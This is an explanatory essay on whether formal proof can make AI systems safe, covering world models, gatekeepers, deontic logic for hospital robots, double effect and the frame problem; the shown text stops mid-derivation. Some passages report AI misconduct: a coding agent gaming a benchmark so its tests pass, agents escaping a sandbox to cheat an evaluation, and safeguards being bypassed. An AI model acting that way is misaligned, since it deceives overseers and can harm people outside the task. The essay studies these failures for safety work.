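# Can logic-based AI safety handle an open world and imprecise values?

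## What logic-based safety proposals claim and the objections they face

A logic-based safety proposal is a plan to make an AI system safe by specifying in a formal language what the system may do, and letting it act only when a proof shows that the action complies. Researchers also call such proposals logicist. The word has a looser sense in AI than in philosophy, where it is associated with Frege and Russell's programmes for formalising mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* apply it to any project that extends what the logician Alonzo Church called "the logistic method" to a new domain of reasoning.

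Logic was proposed as a way to guide machines before it was proposed as a safety measure. In 1959 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, suggested writing a machine's knowledge as sentences in a formal language, which a general-purpose algorithm would use to work out what to do. One of his examples was getting to the airport. According to Belle's *On the relevance of logic for AI*, the main advantage is that outsiders can read and examine such a representation, and can improve the system's behaviour by adding statements to it. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected at once. In *Discussion of the Paper*, he said McCarthy's proposal belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas" and complained that its philosophical assumptions were unclear.

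McCarthy wanted competent machines. The safety proposals give logic a narrower job: some other program may choose the action, and the logic only has to pass or reject it. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, would let robots perform only those actions that are provably permissible under an ethical code chosen by humans. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a whole family of such plans and name its parts. A *world model* is a formal description of the system's environment. A *specification* is a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. Given a proposed action, a verifier looks for a proof that the action meets the specification in the model. In symbols, if M is the model, a the statement that the system performs the action, and S the specification,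 the verifier has to establish

M, a ⊢ S

where the sign ⊢ means "from what stands on the left, one can prove what stands on the right". A component that blocks every action without such a proof is a *gatekeeper*. Designers can also do the proving once, in advance, for a whole program and every case the model allows, and this is *formal verification*. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want both.

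### A robot and an occupied room

Suppose a robot carries parcels between three rooms of an office, and its owner has one rule: the robot must not enter an occupied room. The designer writes the model in *first-order logic*, the most common language for this work. It has names for individual things, predicates for their properties and relations, connectives such as "not", "and" and "if", and the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). Besides the fact that the three rooms are distinct, the model contains these premises:

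- Ana is in room 1 and Ben is in room 2.
- There are no other people: ∀p (Person(p) → (p = Ana ∨ p = Ben)).
- Nobody is in two rooms at once: ∀p ∀r ∀s ((In(p, r) ∧ In(p, s)) → r = s).
- A room is occupied exactly when a person is in it: ∀r (Occupied(r) ↔ ∃p (Person(p) ∧ In(p, r))).

The specification is ∀r (Occupied(r) → ¬Enter(r)), and the robot proposes to enter room 3.

A *proof* is a finite series of steps that a machine can check. Each step is either a premise or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. The proof here starts by assuming that room 3 is occupied, which means that Ana or Ben is in it. But Ana is in room 1, Ben is in room 2, and nobody is in two rooms at once. The assumption contradicts the premises, so room 3 is empty and entering it breaks no rule.

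A *theorem prover* is a program that searches for derivations like this one. In 1956, Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist found a simple one, proving that if p implies q, then not-q implies not-p. By 2000, as Tegmark and Omohundro recount, engineers routinely used provers to check chip designs, and by 2023 users of Lean, a system that checks proofs people write, had proved more than 100,000 theorems.

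A proof system is *sound* if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If the system is sound, the result about room 3 holds in every situation that fits the premises, regardless of the time or where the furniture is. This is a strong guarantee, but the proof doesn't show whether the actual office fits the premises.

This approach can go wrong in two ways. First, the register may be incomplete. If an unregistered visitor is sitting in room 3, the proof is still valid, but one of its premises is false, and the robot drives in on the visitor. Second, the register may be correct but the rule may be flawed. If the robot stops across the doorway of room 1, Ana cannot get out. The robot has complied with the rule because it has not entered an occupied room, but any owner would say this was not what the rule was for.

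In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call the mismatch between model and world the *model gap*, and the mismatch between the written rule and what people wanted the *requirement gap*. In their example, a developer asked a coding agent to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps a value under each name. The agent's code raised throughput sixfold and passed every correctness test because the benchmark used predictable values, which the code regenerated instead of storing. Nobody had written down that a store must keep what its clients put in (the requirement gap), and real clients do not supply predictable values (the model gap). A machine-checked proof against the same requirements and model would not have closed either gap.

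### Closed and open worlds

The premise that failed in room 3 was "there are no other people". Designers seldom establish such a premise by observation. More often it comes from the *closed-world assumption*, the rule that any statement the system cannot find or derive is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gives the example of a flight database in which the system searches for a direct flight from Detroit to Bologna, finds none and answers no. That inference is sensible if the timetable is complete. The same inference from a visitors' book can be wrong, because people can walk into a building without signing the book. An *open world* is a setting like that building, with objects, causes and facts that the formal description does not list.

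Closed-world reasoning is also *nonmonotonic*, meaning that we may have to withdraw a conclusion when we learn a new fact. Classical deduction is monotonic, so extra premises never remove a conclusion. If Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ together with any further ψ still proves φ. Everyday reasoning is nonmonotonic too. If we know that Tweety is a bird and that birds fly, we conclude that Tweety flies, but we take that back when we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

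Suppose the robot learns that a third person, Carla, is in room 3. If its model includes "there are no other people" as an ordinary premise, the new information contradicts that premise, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. If the robot had only inferred that there were no other people because the register listed none, it drops that inference and stays out of the room. The second behaviour is better, but a conclusion that new information can overturn is not a guarantee in the mathematical sense, and the robot may not learn about Carla until it is already through the door.

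### Why proponents want proof

The usual alternative is testing, which only samples behaviour. Ten people can be distributed among the twenty rooms of an office in 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, ways. A million trials would test at most one in ten million of these arrangements, whereas a proof about the robot's control program can cover all of them.

Bringsjord and colleagues argue that someone who trusts software because it did well on test cases is reasoning inductively, so every premise can be true and the conclusion still false. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for several months. They also point out that a self-driving car may cover a million miles without a test driver intervening, but this supports an estimate of its failure rate only while conditions stay the same. If human drivers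 got used to such cars and began to drive more aggressively around them, the estimate would no longer hold. Capable systems can also interfere with the test itself. Krentsel and colleagues cite the agents that broke out of their sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and compromised outside infrastructure in an attempt to cheat.

Another advantage of proof, which Tegmark and Omohundro stress, is that nobody has to trust whoever found it. A proof can be checked mechanically with little computation, even if finding it took great ingenuity. An opaque and possibly hostile AI system could therefore supply the proofs for its own actions, since no amount of intelligence would let it prove a falsehood in a sound proof system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that humans can write a checker in a few hundred lines of code. This is probably the proponents' best argument, because it gets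 stronger as AI systems get better at mathematics.

Krentsel and colleagues distinguish a third mismatch, the *evaluation gap*, which opens when a checker accepts a program that breaks the written requirements in some case the model allows. Testing usually leaves this gap open. A sound proof closes it but does not change the model gap or the requirement gap. The contrast between inductive and deductive trust is therefore less clear than it looks, because someone still had to find out that the register was complete by looking, as a tester does.

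Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) shows on a small scale why this helps. Its system explores puzzle environments, formalises the rules it discovers in Lean, and proves what is reachable and what is impossible, even for sequences of actions it has never tried. When a prediction fails, the error is in a learned rule rather than the reasoning, so researchers can trace it to a particular assumption. But these puzzles have discrete actions and immediate, visible feedback, and assumptions are much harder to check in a setting like an office, where people come and go unseen.

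### Four objections

The *frame problem*, in the narrow sense, is how to state economically what an action leaves unchanged. The premises about Ana and Ben describe the office before the robot moves. To prove anything about its next move, the designer also has to state where Ana and Ben are afterwards. Even the fact that delivering a parcel to room 3 leaves Ana in room 1 does not follow logically from the premises. With 50 kinds of action and 200 facts that can change, writing out every such non-effect could take up to 10,000 statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* (2004) reports that many philosophers see a wider problem behind this one, about how a reasoner knows which facts bear on an action without going through everything it knows.

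A model includes only the conditions its designer thought of. A robot's plan to open a door works if the door is unlocked, no box stands behind it, the battery lasts, and so on, with no evident end to the list. McCarthy named this the qualification problem. Knowledge also goes out of date. Krentsel and colleagues describe a program that runs correctly on a graphics processor until a driver update reduces the memory available to it. A system required to be certain of all such conditions may never find a proof that lets it act, but if it fills the gaps with assumptions, it will sometimes be wrong.

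Duties can conflict. Suppose the office robot has a second rule, that it must bring the defibrillator to anyone who collapses, and Ben collapses in room 2. The second rule requires the robot to go in, and the first forbids it. A human would hardly hesitate to go in. But in classical logic a contradiction proves everything, so a gatekeeper that relies on a classical prover could certify any action. A related difficulty arises after a duty has been broken. A robot that has entered an occupied room by mistake still needs a rule for what it ought to do next, and a bare prohibition on entering doesn't provide one.

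*Values are hard to state exactly.* "Occupied" was easy to define, but the owner's real concern was that the robot should not hurt or hinder anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves call "harm" a vague predicate, with edge cases in which people disagree about whether anyone has suffered it. Philosophers call this feature of ordinary words *open texture*. A designer can substitute something measurable, such as a minimum distance from every person, but a measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it. People are also better at judging a concrete act than at stating the rule they judge it by. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching a checkable certificate to an AI agent's consequential actions. It states that the certificate proves that the action satisfies the encoded rule, and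 it leaves the question of whether that rule reflects safety, law or ethics to governance and risk management.

### What to ask of a proof

To judge a claim that a proof has made a system safe, it helps to ask what was proved, what was assumed, and who supplied the assumptions. For the parcel robot, the proof showed that entering room 3 breaks no rule. It assumed that the register was complete and up to date, and that "do not enter an occupied room" captured what the owner wanted. Neither assumption came from a logician. The receptionist supplied the first and the owner supplied the second.

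Proposals differ most over the last question. In the standard picture of a logicist agent, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, a human designer studies the world and gives the agent its initial beliefs. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to complete it. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have the public deliberate on how much risk is acceptable. In *Algebraic World Model*, the machine gets its premises from its own exploration.

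## Hospital robots bound by a provable ethical code

In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues imagined a hospital in 2020 where robots do the physical work and software agents manage the data. They required every action to be provably permissible. A robot could meet that requirement by standing still while a patient chokes, so they also required robots to do whatever is obligatory, except when duties tie or conflict.

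Human overseers first choose an ethical code, which may be utilitarian, Kantian, religious or a blend, for instance utilitarian rules for dosing painkillers and strict duties about mercy killing. Engineers then write the code in a formal logic and add general truths about time and actions, along with local facts such as the floor plan. A theorem prover works from all of these. If it produces no verdict, the robot suspends its action and consults the overseers.

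In intensive care, waiting for an overseer can hurt someone. The authors' RAIR Lab at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute later simulated a robot that has one health pack and a duty to help two injured soldiers. The robot detects the dilemma and searches for a way out, such as splitting the pack. If it finds none, it forces itself to choose.

### Two patients and four codes

A *deontic logic* is a logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The standard version has an operator for "it ought to be the case that P", but it has no place for the agent who ought to act. With two robots on a ward, overseers need to know whose duty it is. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore used a multi-agent logic that Horty had devised and Murakami had axiomatised. Written with words in place of the paper's symbols, its two main operators are:

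- Ought(a, P): agent a ought to see to it that P.
- Does(a, P): agent a sees to it that P.

In the scenario, robot R1 cares for H1, a trauma patient on life support who should come off it gradually as her strength returns. Robot R2 cares for H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain, and whose painkiller is very expensive. The scenario includes two possible actions, both nasty. In *term*, R1 ends H1's life support without human authorisation, so that her organs can go to five people who will otherwise die soon. In *delay*, R2 withholds H2's painkiller to save the hospital money.

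The authors rate the four possible outcomes with signs instead of numbers, to avoid suggesting that they are adding up utility. The best outcome, rated (+!!), is that neither action happens. Delaying the drug alone gets (−), ending life support alone gets (−!), and doing both gets (−!!). They then use the prover to check, for each of four candidate codes, whether the best outcome follows.

| Code | What it obliges | Outcomes it leaves open | Is (+!!) provable? |
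|---|---|---|---|
| J | R1 carries out *term* | (−!) or (−!!) | No |
| O | R2 does not *delay* | (+!!) or (−!) | No |
| J* | everything in J, and R2 *delays* | (−!!) | No |
| O* | everything in O, and R1 does not carry out *term* | (+!!) | Yes |

The proof for O* is short. O* implies Ought(R1, ¬term), and it also implies O, which gives Ought(R2, ¬delay). If both robots do as they ought, then Does(R1, ¬term) and Does(R2, ¬delay) hold, and the rating formula for that combination gives (+!!). Nothing in O is objectionable, but it does not apply to R1, so it is consistent with R1 killing its patient. A reviewer could easily miss a gap like this in a code with hundreds of rules, but a prover can find it.

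To get from what the robots ought to do to what they actually do, the proof relies on the assumption that they meet all *stringent* obligations. This means that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P, then it does see to it that P. In practice, this assumes that the robots obey, so the proof doesn't cover a programming error that makes R1 cut the power.

People also supplied everything else in the example. Each code names the specific actions at issue, and no one derives the ban on *term* from a principle about killing. Rating the outcomes is a second moral judgement, made before the prover starts. If a hospital administrator had rated five donated organs plus a lower drugs bill as the best outcome, the same four queries would have picked out J*. The prover showed that one code guarantees the outcome people had already rated best.

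Bringsjord and colleagues kept the example simple for a broad readership. They report that they implemented it, and they explain how readers can check the reasoning with a standard first-order prover. A realistic code, they say, would classify every basic action a hospital robot can take. They also give a formula for the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, that a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm:

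∀x ∀y ∀p ((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → Ought(x, ¬p)))

This formula shows how much harder general rules are. It doesn't define "injurious", and read literally, it requires every robot to prevent every injury to anyone.

*Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* points out that even a perfect ethical reasoner would depend on the robot to turn raw perception into morally relevant statements. A robot that mistakes a patient in pain for a sleeping one will choose the wrong action even if its reasoning is correct. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, addressed the related problem of how an agent should decide when other agents send it inconsistent reports.

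### Adding belief, knowledge and intention

The hospital logic can express what a robot ought to do but not what it knows or intends. We usually consider both knowledge and intent before we judge an act. A nurse who gives penicillin to an allergic patient has done something much worse if she knew about the allergy.

The laboratory addresses this with the *deontic cognitive event calculus*. Its core is the event calculus, a first-order theory of which events start and stop which fluents (facts that can change over time). The full calculus adds operators indexed by agent and time. K(a, t, φ) means that agent a knows φ at time t, and B and I express belief and intention in the same way. O(a, t, φ, χ) means that if φ holds, then a ought at t to bring about χ. Obligation is conditional in order to block known contradictions in the standard logic of obligation.

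Treating "knows" as an ordinary predicate can lead to a contradiction. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) gives an example. A detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. The owner is Moe, but the detective doesn't know that Moe is the killer. Ordinary first-order logic lets us replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" anywhere, which implies that the detective does know Moe is the killer. The operators prevent this contradiction by restricting substitution inside what an agent knows or believes.

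The calculus also has rules that connect the operators. Whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent believes it. If an agent believes that a situation holds, believes that it has a duty in that situation, and really has that duty, then the agent intends to fulfil it. This rule of inference about intentions is a weaker form of the earlier premise that robots obey.

The laboratory has studied how this can go wrong. In their lecture slides *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, Bringsjord and Giancola (2019) start from the claim that any agent that is powerful, autonomous and intelligent is dangerous. They formally define *akrasia*, or weakness of will. An akratic agent believes it ought to do one thing, but a desire overrides that belief and it does something it knows is incompatible. Afterwards it believes it should have acted differently. Bringsjord and Giancola describe a demonstration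 with two real robots tempted to violate just-war principles, and they accept that a poorly engineered robot could have an "intellectual" form of akrasia.

### Double effect as a program

With intentions available, the laboratory could formalise a principle that depends on them. The *doctrine of double effect* is a long-standing account of when someone may do good at the price of harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose it partly because of an experiment by Hauser and colleagues, in which a large number of people judged moral dilemmas in line with the doctrine, whatever their ethical views. In their version an action passes if:

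- the action is not in itself forbidden;
- its net benefit exceeds a fixed positive amount, γ;
- the agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones;
- the bad effects are not a means to the good ones;
- if there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to act this way.

The program leaves out the condition about what the agent would rather do, because checking it requires reasoning about situations that did not occur, which is computationally hard.

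The test case is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for two people, P1 and P2, who cannot get out of the way. In one version, the agent can throw a switch that sends the trolley down a side track, where it will kill P3. In the other, there is no switch, but the agent can stop the trolley by pushing P3 in front of it, which will kill him.

Switching and pushing get the same result on most of the conditions. Neither action is forbidden, and each kills one person and saves two. The authors set the value of a death at −1 and γ at 0.5. The agent believes it ought to save P1 and P2, so by the rule about duties it intends to save them, and the prover finds no intention that P3 die.

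The condition about means separates the two cases. To test it, the program removes every statement that mentions P3 from the model and recomputes the outcome. In the switch case, the trolley still changes track and P1 and P2 survive, so P3's death was a side effect. In the push case, nothing stops the trolley and P1 and P2 die, so P3's death was a means of saving them and the push fails the condition.

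The models contained 39 formulas for the switch and 38 for the push, including statements of what stays the same when nobody acts. Simulating the events took between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds, and checking the conditions on prohibition and intention took 0.57 seconds for both cases together. This is an advance on the hospital example, because the program derives the difference between switching and pushing from a general definition. The authors call the definition "far from perfect". It becomes unintuitive when cause and effect involve the same object, as when someone hits a window with a bat and the window breaks, because removing every statement about the window also removes the breakage.

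Much of the input is still written by hand. The authors supplied the duty to save P1 and P2, though they concede that the agent should ideally derive it from more basic premises. They defend the shortcut by noting that experimenters also tell their human subjects to save the pair. They also take the values of outcomes as given, and the calculus cannot handle uncertainty.

Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) note in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* that the doctrine cannot account for self-sacrifice, since someone who jumps in front of the trolley uses harm as a means. An amended version allows self-sacrifice if the agent knows that the harm will fall only on itself.

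The check also requires knowing the system's intentions, which is a more serious limit for present-day AI. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two self-driving cars that must each hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, one to spare the human and the other because it has learned to like killing dogs. Their movements are identical, but only the first car complies. The authors say that a complete black box is impossible to verify this way, and that asking it about its intentions means relying on its honesty. A classical planner has an explicit goal that an engineer can read. The authors allow the underlying system to be a neural network if it exposes its intentions and prohibitions, but they don't show how to extract these from one.

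### Control at operating-system level

Even a good ethical module cannot constrain a robot if another program can bypass it. *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2015) illustrates this with a story set in 2084. A healthcare company adds a bought-in empathy module to its robots for terminally ill patients. One robot looks after a man with leukaemia whose six-year-old daughter will probably end up on the streets when he dies. The robot comes across a television drama about a chemistry teacher with cancer who makes methamphetamine to provide for his family, and the module classifies making the drug for that purpose as the right thing to do.

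Their remedy is an *ethical substrate*, a layer between the robot's sensors and motors and all its higher-level software. It would vet every plan and ideally also every new or updated module. The formal version of the story shows what this adds. It has these premises:

- The empathy module obliges the robot to take care of the patient's needs.
- The patient needs money, so taking care of him requires giving him money, and the robot must have money to give.
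- The robot can get money only by selling drugs or through some other, legal activity, and no such activity is open to it.
- Selling drugs is illegal, and the designers forbid illegal acts.

Each module passes when the robot checks it separately. The contradiction appears only when a prover checks all the statements together, which is how SNARK, a standard prover, found it. The authors say that the 2006 paper's approach was to check modules separately, so they are partly criticizing their own earlier work.

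The prover found the problem because someone had already written down how a robot can get money. If the link between having money and selling drugs were missing, the module would pass. If the premises left out a charity that helps orphans, the robot would report a conflict where none exists. The paper suggests repairing a contradiction with the smallest possible change to the premises, measured, for instance, by counting additions and deletions. But deleting the ban on illegal acts is as small a change as deleting the duty of care, so someone would have to mark some premises as untouchable.

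The authors also name practical obstacles. Their laboratory had no access to the operating systems of healthcare or military robots. Very few people have the training for formal verification, and the substrate would itself need verifying.

### Who selects the code, and what if it is bad

In the 2006 proposal, human overseers select the code, and the authors express no preference among ethical theories. They concede that the method is useless in settings for which nobody can formulate a code, and they urge engineers not to deploy robots in life-or-death situations of that kind. An article in Scientific American argues similarly that ethicists mostly agree about what is permissible in the limited domains where machines work, and that machines should not act autonomously where ethicists disagree. This approach is reasonable for medication reminders but less promising for intensive care, because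 doctors and families often disagree about when to end life support.

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) try to avoid relying on moral intuitions by deriving principles from the formal properties that an agent's reasons must have to be coherent. The principles would then come from a philosophical theory rather than an ethics committee, but someone would still have to accept the theory.

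The laboratory has taken an ethical position of its own. In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) propose AI that locks a gun when firing it would be unethical. They want such systems to be ethically correct even where local law departs widely from standard Western ethical theories. In that case, the overseers are not simply whoever runs the place where the machine works.

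The gun proposal also shows how hard it is to write a rule. It treats killing as wrong because it cuts a person off from all future goals. The formal rule forbids preventing another human from achieving their goals, unless double effect overrides it. If this covers any single goal, a runner who wins a race breaks the rule by stopping the others from winning, but if it covers only the loss of all goals, it doesn't forbid maiming someone.

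The prover would enforce a bad code such as J* as faithfully as O*. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested a version of this problem in three experiments and found it remarkably easy to turn an ethical robot into an unethical one. As Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* explains, their robot calculated how desirable each outcome was for a human, and negating that value made it aggressive. Their robot did not use deontic logic, but the hospital example has the same weakness, because removing the "not" from both obligations in O* gives the obligations in J*.

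In CIO's *AI researcher says amoral robots pose a danger to humanity*, Bringsjord said he was worried about people making machines do evil as well as about machines doing it on their own. To prevent tampering, the laboratory would move the controls into the operating system and eventually into immutable hardware. That would help against a thief who steals a military robot and wipes its ethical software, but not against an owner who installs a bad ethical code from the start. It also makes an honest mistake in the code harder to correct.

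### What the expressive logic costs

The 2006 hospital logic is *decidable*, meaning that some procedure always stops with a correct answer about whether a formula is provable. The later calculus contains full first-order logic, which is undecidable. A complete first-order prover will eventually find a proof if one exists, but if none exists it may search forever.

This matters particularly for double effect, because two of its conditions are met when no proof exists. The prover must fail to derive that the action is forbidden, and fail to derive that the agent intends harm. If the prover stops at a time limit, its failure does not show that no proof exists. Missing premises cause a similar problem, since a prohibition that nobody wrote down cannot block an action. These two conditions are therefore weaker than the original demand for a proof that the action is permissible.

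Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reply that software verification routinely copes with undecidability, and they suggest libraries of common proof patterns to shorten the search. The 2006 paper estimated that an ethical code, its domain and the background truths would total at most four million formulas, and argued that provers could already handle that many quickly in a known domain. The trolley models are about a hundred thousand times smaller, so their running times are little evidence of how provers would perform in a hospital.

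In the gun simulations, the prover took less than a second on a laptop to show that a murderer's gun must lock, and three seconds to show that the guns of the police officers confronting him must not lock. The program was not optimised, but three seconds is a long delay for an officer in that situation.

ShadowProver, the program behind these results, gets its speed from a technique called *shadowing*. It replaces each statement about belief or obligation with a plain symbol, so that an ordinary first-order prover can work on the rest. If that prover fails, the program applies the special rules for belief and obligation, adds the conclusions, and tries again. In 2019 Govindarajulu and colleagues still listed proving the algorithm sound and complete as future work. They also could not compare it directly with other provers, because no similar reasoners for the calculus existed. Until someone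 proves soundness, trust in a robot's certificate depends partly on the prover's track record, which is the kind of evidence the 2006 paper's approach was meant to replace.

### Ranking actions instead of proving them permissible

Drechsler and Plump (2026) give up some of this expressive power in *Formal Raising*. In their system, each ethical property has a priority and a yes-or-no test for whether an action violates it. Their illustrative list puts protection of life at 100, avoiding serious harm at 90, autonomy at 70, truthfulness at 50 and privacy at 40. To compare two actions, a short C program finds the highest priority at which their numbers of violations differ, and ranks the action with fewer violations at that priority higher. If an attacker asks where someone is, telling the truth violates protection of life and lying violates truthfulness, so the program ranks lying higher without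 a separate exception for lies that save lives.

Such a comparison always ends, and when two actions tie at every level, the program reports that the ethical code does not decide between them. Designers can also declare a property hard, so that an action violating it loses to any action that violates no hard property. The paper states that the program should report when no admissible action exists, but its published comparison routine still ranks two actions that both violate hard properties. An engineer would need to add a separate check to make a robot refuse both.

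The simpler scheme does not represent intentions or means, which double effect would use to rule out killing H1 for her organs in the intensive-care case. Ending her life support endangers a life, so the outcome depends on whether the designer decides that keeping her alive also endangers the five people waiting for organs. If not, the life property protects H1. If so, the actions tie on that property, because the program counts violated properties and not people, and lower priorities such as autonomy determine the choice.

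Drechsler and Plump acknowledge this dependence. A correct comparison can still favour the wrong action if the model classifies manipulation as honest persuasion. They don't claim that their ordering is universally right and, like Bringsjord and colleagues, they leave the choice of code to institutions. But outsiders can inspect and dispute a table of priorities more easily than a set of modal formulas.

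The "raising" in the title refers to a plan to use the program's verdicts both during training and at the moment of action, for instance by turning ties into new training examples. A language model could draft formal properties from policy documents, and human experts would approve them. So far the authors have built only the program that compares actions. They consider verifying a language model's internals unrealistic with current techniques, and would instead check its tool calls, memory operations and safety-critical decisions.

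## The frame problem and the Yale shooting example

Some of the formulas in the trolley program only stated what stays the same when nobody acts. McCarthy and his colleague Patrick Hayes found that they needed such statements in 1969, when they tried to prove that a person could start a conversation by looking up a number in the telephone book and dialling it. Nothing in their premises implied that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home. They added the missing premises by hand and named the general difficulty the frame problem.

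Their formal language, the *situation calculus*, is still in use. *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (Soutchanski, 2025) teaches a version in which a *situation* is a history of actions. S₀ is the initial situation, in which nobody has done anything yet, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Fluents take a situation as an argument, so Loaded(do(wait, S₀)) means that the gun is loaded after someone has waited. An *effect axiom* states what an action changes, and a *frame axiom* states that an action leaves some fluent unchanged.

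The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the frame problem gives an example that shows how little follows without frame axioms. A red object is in the house. Painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving it gives it a new position. Someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. Classical logic proves from these premises that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because the premises don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

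With 100 actions and 50 fluents, a designer needs close to 5,000 frame axioms. Soutchanski's worst-case count is twice as high, because a designer may need separate axioms for a fluent that stays true and one that stays false. If an axiom is missing, a gatekeeper cannot prove that some harmless action is harmless, so it blocks the action. A false frame axiom is more dangerous, because it can support a proof that a harmful action is safe. Even "moving an object does not change its colour" is false if someone moves the object into a pot of paint.

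### Minimising abnormal changes

People don't learn 5,000 frame axioms. They assume that things stay as they are unless something changes them. McCarthy tried to capture this with a single axiom about abnormality:

(Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s)) → Holds(f, do(a, s))

If fluent f holds in a situation, and f is not abnormal with respect to action a there, then f still holds after a. The designer adds axioms for the known exceptions, such as that being awake is abnormal with respect to going to sleep. For everything else, McCarthy proposed *circumscription*, a way of reasoning as if the only abnormalities were those the axioms require.

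The exact definition uses "model" in the logician's sense, which differs from the world model of a safety proposal. Such a model is one complete way things could be that makes all the axioms true. A model is *minimal* if no other model agrees with it on everything else and has only some of its abnormalities. A statement follows by circumscription if it is true in every minimal model.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this out on a very short story. They worked at Yale, and the story became known as the Yale shooting problem. It has four axioms:

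- The victim is alive in S₀.
- After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
- If the gun is loaded and someone shoots, the victim is dead afterwards, and his being alive is abnormal with respect to that shot.
- McCarthy's axiom about abnormality holds.

Someone loads the gun, waits, and shoots. These actions lead from S₀ to S₁, S₂ and S₃. No axiom connects waiting with any change, so the gun should still be loaded in S₂ and the victim should be dead in S₃. But Hanks and McDermott found two minimal models:

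| Model | S₁, after loading | S₂, after waiting | S₃, after shooting | Its only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim dies | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead | "alive" with respect to the shot |
| The victim survives | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive | "loaded" with respect to the wait |

In the model where the victim survives, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. This is absurd, but it satisfies the axioms. If nothing is abnormal about the shot, the gun cannot have been loaded in S₂. It was loaded in S₁, so something abnormal must have happened during the wait.

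Every model has at least one abnormality. If a model had none, the gun would stay loaded during the wait, and the shot would then make "alive" abnormal. Both models in the table have exactly one abnormality, so both are minimal, and circumscription proves only that the victim is either alive or dead in S₃.

Hanks and McDermott got the same result with Raymond Reiter's default logic, with McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic, and with a different way of representing time. Researchers already knew that default rules can produce rival sets of conclusions. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, these rules don't settle whether Nixon, who was both, was a pacifist. Those two rules conflict, and a logic probably shouldn't favor either one. But the shooting story has only one default rule, and its outcome is obvious to people.

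The danger depends on what a system does with rival conclusions. Reiter saw default reasoning as picking one consistent set of conclusions and working within it until new information forces a change. A robot built that way could pick the set in which the victim survives and certify the shot as harmless. A gatekeeper that accepts only what holds in every minimal model blocks the shot, but it also can't approve useful actions. Suppose a robot charges a defibrillator, waits for people to stand clear, and delivers a shock to stop a patient's abnormal heart rhythm. The axioms have the same form as those for the gun, so the robot cannot prove that the treatment will work.

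### Repairing the default

The abnormal change happens earlier in the model where the gun unloads itself than in the model where the victim dies. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring *chronologically minimal* models, in which abnormal changes happen as late as possible. This selects the model where the victim dies.

The preference works for predicting what happens next, but not for explaining what has already happened. If a woman parks her car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening, the preference implies that it was stolen just before she looked. Hanks and McDermott also note that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to think the gun was no longer loaded.

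Vladimir Lifschitz developed a version of circumscription that could express a preference about time. Hanks and McDermott replied that the axiom producing the desired conclusions cannot justify them, because designers have to know which conclusions they want before they can write it. The result was part of a larger disappointment for McDermott, who had co-written a textbook around Hayes's project of writing down common sense in logic. In a 1987 paper, he reported "mostly negative conclusions" about the project's progress and prospects.

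Other researchers later collected test stories, with names such as the Stolen Car, the Stuffy Room and the Russian Turkey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on logic-based AI, they commonly agree that a good formalism has to do well on a large set of these. This is a sensible way to do research, but it bases trust in the formalism on a sample of cases, and proponents of logic-based safety wanted proof so that they would not have to rely on samples.

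### Reiter's successor-state axiom

Several later solutions start from the observation that nothing *caused* the gun to unload. Reiter's is the easiest to state and needs only classical logic. The designer writes one axiom for each fluent, covering everything that can make it true or false, instead of a general default about change. Soutchanski derives the axiom in steps that also work for the gun. We assume, as in the encyclopedia's version of the story, that firing empties the gun.

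First, collect the effects on Loaded. One action makes it true and one makes it false:

a = load → Loaded(do(a, s))

a = shoot → ¬Loaded(do(a, s))

Next, assume that these lists are complete. Soutchanski calls this the *causal completeness assumption*. It gives two more statements, known as explanation closure axioms:

(¬Loaded(s) ∧ Loaded(do(a, s))) → a = load

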